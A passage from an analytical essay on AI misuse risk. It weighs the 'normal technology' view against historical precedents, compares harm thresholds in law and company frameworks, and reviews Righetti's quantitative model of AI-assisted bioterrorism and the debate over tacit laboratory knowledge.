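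Defenders have used Mythos in the same way. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used private access to the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. This gives some support to the ordinary dual-use view, but they had a head start because Anthropic had not yet released the model to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access can help for a short time.

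The choice of baseline can also mislead. Suppose each new model makes attacks 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did. An analyst who compares each model only with its predecessor will report a small marginal risk ten times in a row, by which point attacks are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start. Comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year would show this growth. Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, Tse and colleagues also want developers to be more cautious before they publish one, and to pause and investigate further at lower levels of dangerous capability.

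Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only known risks, not "unknown unknowns". This gap is modest for someone studying fraud but much bigger for someone worried about Bostrom's black ball, an invention that destroys whoever makes it, because people may well not recognise such an invention until they have it.

### Extraordinary interventions

The 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson thinks highly of *AI as Normal Technology* and agrees with much of what it says about jobs, but Kapoor and Narayanan say he finds it too relaxed about danger. He suggested that if AI is abnormal, the government may have to stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan call this an extraordinary intervention and give three features that make a policy more or less extraordinary.

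An extraordinary policy tends to have three features. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has happened. It burdens people who did nothing wrong, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse and its honest customers. And it bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders. A policy can be extraordinary without all three, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out such policies. They say that the more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if a less restrictive policy would also work.

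The US government provided a test case in June 2026. Early in the month, the White House set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share new models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model. It lifted both restrictions by the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of an arbitrary process with obscure rules and contested legal authority, and the restrictions had all three features. Officials acted on what attackers might do, the restrictions burdened two companies and their customers, and the executive branch made the decision without a new law.

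Kapoor and Narayanan call American export controls on AI chips a modest intervention, and they think testing models before release could be useful if it gave defenders time to prepare. They worry about where stricter policies would lead. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government determined to keep dangerous capabilities from the public would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would face the same choice again with the next powerful technology. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, adds in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that tight control could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while leaving the weaknesses in computer systems unrepaired.

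Two of the three features are less decisive than they look. Requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA also burdens people who did nothing wrong, yet Kapoor and Narayanan support it. Most safety law imposes such burdens, so what matters is how heavy they are. Their preference for demonstrated harm is reasonable for fraud or hacking, where society can learn from the first few cases, but nobody could wait for a demonstration of an attack that might end civilisation. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for precaution in principle, but they don't say what evidence would justify it in a case like that.

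### Dynamite, bomb manuals and encryption

Kapoor and Narayanan use historical examples to argue that people have often overreacted to new technology. The examples are brief, and not all of them support that claim.

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Miners and builders took it up quickly, and so did terrorists. Irish republicans bombed London in the 1880s, anarchists attacked officials and crowds in several countries, and a bomb on Wall Street killed more than 30 people in 1920. In 1883, Britain's parliament took a single day to pass a law against possessing explosives in suspicious circumstances. Kapoor and Narayanan note that in the United States the bombings encouraged the growth of surveillance by what became the FBI, and that the public accepted this increase in government power. Dynamite remained on sale, bombings continued, and no country collapsed because of them.

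Dynamite, like AI, was cheap, useful and available to people with a grudge, and reassuringly few of them used it as a weapon. But governments can license dynamite, shops can lock it away, and each bomb uses some up, whereas copying an AI model costs almost nothing. A bomb also doesn't spread the way a disease does. The history of dynamite is good evidence about how often people want to kill strangers, but fairly poor evidence about how many they could kill with a different weapon.

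The fear of bomb-making instructions on the internet was closer to the present one because it was about knowledge. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making online. Congress passed a much narrower version in 1999, which applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The instructions stayed online, and some attackers used them. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, had instructions from an online magazine.

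The fear of online bomb-making instructions was justified, but the harm was limited, and a ban would have affected chemistry teachers as well as terrorists. This is probably the best precedent for the ordinary dual-use view. Web pages make the same kind of knowledge available as AI does, but they cannot answer a question about what went wrong. Whether that difference matters depends largely on how much tacit knowledge is needed. The precedent is also limited because a homemade bomb can do only so much damage, however good the instructions are.

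In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Officials feared that criminals and foreign enemies would communicate in secret, and they proposed giving the police a back door into encryption products. Prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread abroad. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption method to show how silly it was to treat a few lines of text as a weapon. Court rulings and policy changes eventually ended most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

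Encryption is the precedent most like AI in form, since both are software that anyone can copy across a border. Criminals started using it, as officials had predicted, and police still complain about messages they cannot read. But encryption is mainly a defensive technology, and it can hide a plot without making the weapon any deadlier. The fact that it turned out well shows that people get around controls on software and that such controls can cost a great deal. It doesn't show that every dangerous piece of software will turn out to be safe.

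### Nuclear weapons and dangerous biology

In 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are still only nine. Governments limited the spread with a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise how much effort and money this took, and say the limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

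They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are public knowledge and rivals can catch up within months. Supporters of restrictions reply that the best models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared chips with uranium. The comparison works better for building a model than for using one. Someone who steals or downloads a finished model avoids most of the cost of making it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

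Nuclear weapons are therefore a poor model for how to control AI, but they are also an awkward precedent for anyone who thinks ordinary policy is always enough. The world treated them as exceptional and kept them from nearly everyone, so we can't infer what would happen if millions of people could use one from the fact that no terrorist ever has.

Of the five disputes, the one over dangerous biological research most resembles the worry about AI and pathogens. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, submitted papers on how they had altered a dangerous animal virus so that it spread more easily between laboratory mammals. They wanted to help health officials recognise a coming pandemic. An advisory board to the US government feared that someone might copy the work and asked the journals to leave out the methods. The Dutch government made its team apply for an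 export licence before sending the paper abroad. Researchers in the field stopped such experiments for about a year. The board changed its mind after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

In 2011 officials learned how hard it is to suppress a finished paper that many scientists have already seen. In 2012 the US government began to require reviews of certain experiments with dangerous pathogens that it funded. It stopped funding some of the riskiest work in 2014, allowed funding again in 2017 under a special review, and suspended it once more in 2025. These rules mostly apply before an experiment begins, when there are no results to suppress.

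There is no public record of an attack based on either paper. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) point out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that genetic engineering and gene synthesis did not lead to the worst cases people had predicted either, and that biological weapons have still been used very rarely. They put AI in the same category, though their forecast was about AI as it was in 2024 and covered only the next few years.

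Like AI, the papers could help either a vaccine designer or a murderer, and nobody could withdraw them once they were published. But far fewer people could use them. At most a few thousand had the training to repeat the experiments, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence of what a much larger group would do.

The histories of dynamite, bomb manuals and encryption support Kapoor and Narayanan's argument quite well, but one person can do only limited harm with each of these. Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens can do far more, and governments introduced special controls for both and kept them. History favours ordinary policy if AI mostly helps people commit fraud, hack computers and build ordinary bombs, but if it helps them cause pandemics, similar dangers have often been restricted.

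### Whether past survival is evidence

Thompson accepts that it is normal for a technology to start a contest between attack and defence, as locks did with lockpicks, and for the two sides to settle into a new balance "without destroying the world". He doubts that AI will follow this pattern. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." A model trained to write software may turn out to be good at hacking, and even its developers may not know in advance what else it can do, in which case cars and power stations are a weak guide to how AI will behave.

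The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress in AI, replied to the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply, co-written by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, compares the argument from history with a mistake some people made about COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. The "growthers" looked at how quickly cases were multiplying and expected a global pandemic. The "base-raters" pointed out that the world usually does not change very fast, and that the alarming forecasts depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well in other countries as in China. The reply doesn't claim that every scare is justified, but it objects that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as though they were certain of safety.

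The example is a good one, but it applies only partly to AI misuse. By March 2020, people could extrapolate from case numbers and compare them with earlier pandemics. There is no similar rising count of AI-assisted mass killings. Models are becoming more capable, but the two sides disagree about how far that leads to more attacks. Most of the AI Futures Project's reply is also about AI systems that turn against their users, and the Project concedes that measuring the balance between attack and defence makes sense for some other risks.

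Using past survival as evidence has a more basic problem. If an earlier technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to list precedents, so any list we can read will show that humanity survived, whether the technologies were safe or people were lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence, but the problem applies mainly to extinction. If a technology had let a small group kill ten million people, survivors would have recorded it, and no such event is on record. The precedents are therefore better evidence against a catastrophe of that size than against extinction.

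The length of the record doesn't settle much either. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that something will happen on the next trial, when it has never happened in *n* trials, at 1/(*n* + 2). The chance that the next technology is fatal is then one in seven if only the five technologies above count as trials, but about one in a thousand if a thousand inventions count. Neither figure is very reliable, because nobody knows which inventions to count.

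Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk are guesses that can differ by orders of magnitude, because there is no useful group of past events to estimate from and no precise model of the risk. This lets them answer critics who offer a confident probability of doom, but by the same reasoning, history cannot show that the risk is low.

The best argument for treating misuse as an ordinary dual-use problem does not depend on the risk being low. Its proponents assume that AI will follow familiar patterns unless specific evidence suggests otherwise, and they look for policies that would still help if they were wrong. Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early would be useful against a terrorist with or without AI, or against a natural disease. Restrictions on models would be useful only while they held, and a country that had relied on them would have little other protection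 if someone found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model. Proponents also think a free society should not limit what people do because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare, so the charge that they treat uncertainty as safety is not quite fair. Writers at the AI Futures Project support several of the same policies and call the pair perhaps 75% allies. But they doubt that spreading a technology widely makes a society better able to respond to shocks. They ask whether a government that wanted to cut off money to terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. That is a fair question for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their own defence against bioweapons relies on suppliers that a government can identify and regulate.

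People still disagree about whether to restrict the models as well, and a few months of delay could help much more in some fields than in others. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think software companies may have needed only a few weeks to repair the flaws Mythos could find. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and safer buildings take much longer, so a government that waited for a dangerous biological model before starting on them would probably be too late, even if it delayed the model's release.

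## A middle view in which misuse is catastrophic but not existential

A government can have good reason to delay a dangerous biological AI model, or to stockpile vaccines, without believing that a plague could end civilisation. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in which senior leaders responded to an imaginary pandemic. In the scenario, which O'Prey and Teran describe in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, an extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million.

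Sixty million people is 0.75% of humanity. That is about three times as many as died because of COVID-19, and no terrorist group has ever killed close to that many. But more than 99% of people would survive, and humanity recovered from the Black Death, which killed a much larger share.

People who take the middle view think that AI misuse could kill thousands or even millions of people, and this justifies special safeguards whether or not misuse could also cause extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) fits this view, since it counts several million deaths as catastrophic and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. Most of Amodei's argument also fits this view. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quantifies the danger and concludes that it "demands action, but not overreaction".

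Forecasters have also treated catastrophe and extinction as separate questions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Both groups thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either outcome. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so it provides little evidence about what chatbots have changed.

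Which of these views people hold affects how much they should be willing to give up to prevent misuse. Someone who thinks a model could end civilisation may accept almost any restriction on it, while someone who expects it to cause a certain number of deaths a year can weigh those deaths against the harm a restriction would do, including slowing medical research.

### Harm thresholds in law and company policy

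California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both laws treat a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

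AI companies have their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of "severe harm", and Righetti quotes its definition of the term. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Harm it refers to | Place on the severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | 50 deaths would be 1 person in 160 million |
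| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 1,000 deaths would be 1 person in 8 million |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No figure |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | COVID-19 caused about 20 million deaths, or 0.25% of humanity |

An attack like the one on the Tokyo subway would probably meet the legal threshold, because serious injuries count too and thousands of people went to hospital. At the upper end, CB-2 has no limit, so it could cover extinction, but a pandemic five times as deadly as COVID-19 would surely qualify and would kill 1.25% of humanity.

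The case for these rules does not depend on extinction, so someone who thought extinction impossible could support all of them. This doesn't mean that legislators or companies have rejected the existential claim, since a law that applies at 50 deaths also covers human extinction.

The companies also specify whom a model would have to help. Anthropic's CB-1 covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI's "High" level covers help for novices who want to make known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. CB-2 and OpenAI's "Critical" level mainly cover help for experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains the principle behind such levels, which is that the company promises to introduce stricter safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing.

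It is often hard to tell whether a model has reached a level. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1, as a precaution. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a year later, it still found it hard to be confident about CB-1. It also admitted that "many models already" give significant help on a literal reading of CB-2, but it thinks that reading misses the danger it has in mind and expects to revise the wording. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

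Companies have tended to take precautions before they were sure of the danger. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached the company's High level for biology, but treated the model as if it did. Bengio and colleagues found in the *International AI Safety Report* that several developers were similarly unable to rule out the danger. Failing to rule out a danger is a weak finding, but it can justify a precaution if the harm is large and the precaution is fairly easy to take.

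Companies' thresholds also differ in ways that have little to do with the models. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks after it completed 2 out of 10 attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 6 out of 10, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It limited access to the model even though its policy didn't require a response. OpenAI has since announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it put GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks.

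### Righetti's model of an attack

Company tests measure what a model can do. Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, wanted to know how many deaths those abilities might lead to. He considers only attacks in which up to five people, acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, release a contagious virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Because he leaves out governments, larger groups like Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons that do not spread from person to person, he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given ability.

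The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could do everything else without being stopped, the share who would want to in a given year, the chance that the virus would spread, and the number of deaths if it did.

To count people, he started with American records of how many students earn each kind of degree every year. He multiplied by the number of graduating classes still of working age, removed people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the world. This gave him about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others.

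He estimates that about 20% of the biologists could make a known virus, compared with 1% of the science graduates and 0.1% of the others. These shares depend partly on how long people would keep working. He estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey that, among would-be attackers who put in a month's work, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. An AI system that helped only people willing to work for a year would therefore help very few would-be attackers.

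Laboratory skill is no use to someone whom the police or a suspicious supplier stops. With no direct data on this, Righetti looked at other difficult crimes. Of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War, two injured their target, a success rate of about 6%. Of 23 elaborate heists, 18 succeeded, or 78%. He put the rate at about 67% for the biologists and 26% for everyone else, on the assumption that they had already managed the laboratory work. (Some of his tables label these figures as the share who would be caught, but he uses them as the share who would succeed.)

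Motive is the hardest quantity to estimate. Righetti found about two cases in the past 30 years in which science graduates might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He settled on yearly rates of 0.3 per million for the biologists, 0.03 for the graduates and 0.01 for the others. Public records may miss many cases. They show about eight American incidents this century involving ricin, a poison, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him they believed the true number of people with the intention was above ten a year.

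Righetti estimates that an attack would still have only a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, because experts disagree about whether any known virus would be suitable, an attacker might choose the wrong one, and health officials might contain the outbreak. He bases his estimate of deaths on records of natural epidemics, with a central figure of 2.5 million and a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million.

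### Results with and without AI

Righetti then supposes that AI systems pass two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, they raise the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points. In the second, they help people write attack plans that a panel of security experts grades as satisfactory. He also assumes that nobody has added safeguards in response.

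| Central estimate | Biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Could do the rest without being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

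He ran the model 100,000 times, varying each quantity within its range. Eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) then read a draft and gave their own estimates. The table gives central results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Result | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
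| Yearly chance of an epidemic, all reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, all reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, experts only | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The published values are rounded simulation results, so they do not multiply exactly. For example, a 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths would be 3,750 expected deaths a year, not 2,000.

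Expected deaths are an average over many possible years. In nearly all of them nobody would die in such an attack, but hundreds of thousands or millions of people would die in the rest. If the annual chance stayed at 1.05% for ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic in that time would be about 10%. The low and high ends of Righetti's interval give ten-year chances of 1.5% and 74%.

The reviewers broadly agreed with Righetti, but this is weaker support than it appears. They had read his reasoning and seen his numbers before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Their answers also varied so much that some of their 90% intervals did not overlap. The experts also expected AI to add far fewer deaths than Righetti did. Their median estimate rose by only 2,000 deaths a year, although they expected the chance of an epidemic to triple.

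### More capable people, less motive

With AI, the number of capable people in the model rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. The risk grows more slowly because nearly all the newcomers are science graduates or people with no science degree, and Righetti assumes that they are much less likely than biologists to attempt an attack.

Righetti doubled the attempt rates for graduates and others, reasoning that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Without this change, his central estimates would give roughly a fourfold increase in risk instead of a sevenfold one. Several reviewers declined to raise the rates at all, and one called doing so too speculative.

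AI also changes who poses the danger. Multiplying the central estimates puts biologists at about three-quarters of the baseline risk. With AI, their share falls to about a fifth, while science graduates account for about 60%. Vetting people who work in virology laboratories would then miss most of the risk.

Amodei expects newcomers to be more dangerous per person than the experts, and if he is right, the risk could rise more than elevenfold. Righetti ranks biologists highest because they know such weapons are possible and have a better chance of making one. His reviewers disagreed about whether scientific training makes people more or less likely to become radicals, and there are too few historical cases to settle the question.

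### A larger survey of experts

For a separate 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That threshold is ten times the one in Righetti's definition, but the question was not limited to lone attackers.

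The median expert put the chance at 0.3% in a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at working out why experiments had failed. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, though most participants had not expected AI to do so until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers would imply that the risk was already about five times the baseline. But they might reasonably conclude from the early result that the test was easier than they had thought, or that it measured less of what an attacker needs. The test also measures how well a model answers questions, and good answers may not enable a beginner to do the work.

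The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their best models closed and protected them against jailbreaking, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Those measures would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The experts were estimating this reduction, which nobody has observed.

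Righetti used answers from this survey to choose some of his inputs, and his superforecaster reviewers had taken part in it. The two studies are therefore not independent, though both suggest that AI could multiply a small yearly risk several times.

### The case for safeguards

Righetti's estimated increase from 2,000 to 14,000 expected deaths a year amounts to 12,000 extra deaths. He values each life at about $8.75 million, a figure the US government uses to decide how much to spend on saving a life. This puts the cost of the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion.

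Suppose that filtering a model's answers and checking its users cost $5 billion a year, including the cost to honest users, and removed half of the extra risk. At the central estimate, this reduction would be worth $50 billion a year, far more than it cost. At the bottom of the range, it would be worth $5 billion, so society would break even. The cost figure is invented, but officials make this kind of comparison for road safety or clean air, and it does not involve extinction.

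The argument also limits what governments should do. A measure costing $2 trillion a year could not be worth it even at the top of the range, unless it had other benefits. Righetti compares his preferred approach to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. He thinks that without AI the risk from lone attackers ranks well below other public health priorities, and that preventing even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year has to compete for money with work on natural pandemics and other diseases.

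The value of a safeguard can also depend on what else happens. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share with a motive to attack rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Keeping laboratory help away from attackers would therefore save many more lives if more people wanted to commit mass killings.

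Anterola and colleagues apply the same kind of calculation to cyberattacks, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. In their illustration, a highly capable model available to everyone adds about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, about $50 billion of it from common crimes such as phishing and standard malware. Anterola and colleagues stress that they chose many of the inputs themselves and left out any benefit to defenders from AI.

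Most of the $68 billion yearly total comes from small crimes, none of which would come close to California's threshold for catastrophe of $1 billion in a single incident. Banks, insurers and police already deal with losses like these. An epidemic that killed a million people would look similar as an annual average, but hospitals and governments would have to deal with all of it at once. Expected harm is useful for comparing the cost of safeguards, but it hides this difference between a steady loss and a rare disaster, which is a large part of what people mean by "catastrophic".

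### The worst cases may matter most

People who worry about extinction can accept Righetti's model and still reject the conclusion that the danger is limited. The upper figure of 10 million deaths is about 0.1% of humanity. Worse outcomes are possible because that figure is the top of a 90% interval, but extinction would kill 800 times as many people. Righetti took his range from natural epidemics that humanity survived, so the model is not evidence for or against a risk of extinction.

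A small chance of something much worse could outweigh everything in the model. With a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic, suppose that one such epidemic in 6,000 killed everyone. That would add 14,000 expected deaths a year, doubling the total. At one in 1,000 it would add 84,000, and at one in a million it would add 84, which is too few to matter in practice. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these probabilities. Many people who worry about extinction would add that it also prevents all future lives, which a count of present deaths leaves out.

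Righetti's own results also depend heavily on rare, very bad outcomes. The estimates of average epidemic size that he compared were mostly between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they dropped to between 400,000 and 1.1 million when he excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million. His headline figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulations. The mean is the right figure for comparing costs with expected deaths, and it would be higher because a few runs produced enormous death tolls. If the results follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for lopsided data, the mean would be about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year.

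He also considers a worse case, in which AI or other tools help to discover new viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, with an interval of 4,000 to 985,000. Nearly all the increase comes from deadlier epidemics, for which he raises the upper figure to 100 million deaths, which would still be 1.25% of humanity.

The worst cases may be less likely than history alone would suggest. Forecasters in the larger survey, especially the experts, gave man-made epidemics that kill more than 100 million people much lower odds than the record of natural epidemics seems to imply. Righetti suggests that a virus that could cause one may be much harder to make on purpose. But this is a judgement about something nobody has tried, and it can't exclude a one-in-6,000 chance.

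Supporters of the middle view can justify safeguards without estimating the risk of extinction. But to show that those safeguards are enough, they would have to argue separately that extinction is impossible or extremely unlikely.

### Guesses about events without precedent

Critics on the other side object to the model's numbers. No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so there is no successful case to check the model against. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about estimates of AI risk in general. The model also multiplies six uncertain quantities, which may make the result look more scientific than any of its inputs.

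Righetti's own evidence supports part of this. The reviewers' uncertainty grew as they moved along the chain. Their ranges typically spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of people, two for the chance of an epidemic, and three for deaths. One reviewer complained that the process "seems like it would compound any errors in estimation". Righetti also notes that Bunn and Mueller, two scholars of nuclear terrorism, used similar models of it but reached very different conclusions.

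Errors can also understate the risk. People who estimate an attacker's chance of completing a long chain of steps often forget that someone who has completed the early ones is probably unusually able and determined, so they set the probabilities of the later steps too low. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker who has several ways to complete a step needs only one of them to work, so a model that allows for a single route will underestimate the chance of success.

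The same authors, who want common thresholds for all AI companies, tried to set one for biological weapons but decided the evidence was too thin to support a number. They were willing to publish a figure for cyberattacks, where there are records of losses and tests on simulated networks. For biology, they found that most tests measure knowledge and planning, and that there are no agreed tests of what AI adds in the later, practical stages. Their decision is a useful warning about the evidence because they wanted to set a number.

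But a government still has to decide whether to require safeguards, and refusing to estimate the risk does not make that decision less of a guess. Righetti's model at least lets readers see which guesses matter. A critic who thinks the risk is a hundred times lower can say whether the difference comes from motive, skill or the difficulty of starting an epidemic, and others can argue about that.

The model is better suited to finding policies that make sense across most of its range, and it would be a mistake to use the figure of 14,000 deaths as a forecast or to set a legal limit at a particular number of expected deaths. Checks on DNA orders and filters on the most dangerous questions may well make sense across that range if they are cheap enough, but a ban on all biological AI would be much harder to justify.

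## Whether AI gives attackers the skills they lack

In Righetti's model, 1% of science graduates could make a dangerous virus without AI, and 11% could with it. Whether AI could really make that much difference depends on what stops graduates now. If they mainly lack information, such as which method to use or why the last attempt failed, AI can supply it, and newer models will supply it better. If they lack hands-on practice, or colleagues who have done the work before, good answers may not help them much.

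### The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk

People have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the people making these predictions keep mistaking written instructions for skill. She studies biological weapons at George Mason University and has recorded oral histories of the Cold War programmes.

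Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it, then sent samples and extensive protocols to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and they needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to their own equipment and conditions. The plant took five years to achieve production, and the final weapon differed from the original design. The producers of a Soviet smallpox weapon had the same difficulty and also needed the designers on site.

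The people at Stepnogorsk were professionals with a state behind them, so inexperience can't explain the delay. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they lacked several kinds of tacit knowledge:

- Personal knowledge belongs to one individual and comes from years of practice. Some of it is unconscious, so a scientist may not know which habits make an experiment work.
- Communal knowledge belongs to a team. No member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up.
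- Organisational knowledge lies in how an institution divides up work and passes on what people learn.

A chatbot learns mostly from what people have written, so it helps least with knowledge that nobody has written down. Secret programmes are also bad at building up this unwritten knowledge, because the precautions they take to avoid detection make it harder for their members to learn from one another.

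The case is weaker evidence about contagious weapons than about anthrax. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from one person to another, so a state that wants to kill many people with it has to produce a lot. An attacker with a contagious agent might not need anything like a Soviet factory. It is also unclear how much of the visitors' help depended on hands-on skill and how much they could have explained over the telephone. An AI system might replace only the explanations.

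### How long laboratory skills take to learn

In October 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio published a reply to this kind of argument, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors say that critics treat very different skills as a single obstacle, making it look harder to overcome than it is. They rank the skills by how long a beginner would need to learn them.

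| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but say the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, about 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems, and teenagers have edited bacterial genes at home.

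Most of these people, though, had a teacher and exercises chosen because students could finish them. The times in the table are also the authors' estimates, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

Both sides think it can take years to learn to adapt a process to a new site or solve a problem nobody has described, which is where Stepnogorsk got stuck. They disagree about whether an attacker would need these skills. SecureBio's view depends on there being a route that doesn't require them, and nobody can prove in public that such a route exists without publishing it.

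### Tests on a screen

The easiest experiments involve no laboratory work. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, most of which describe practical work that has gone wrong and ask what to do about it. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000.

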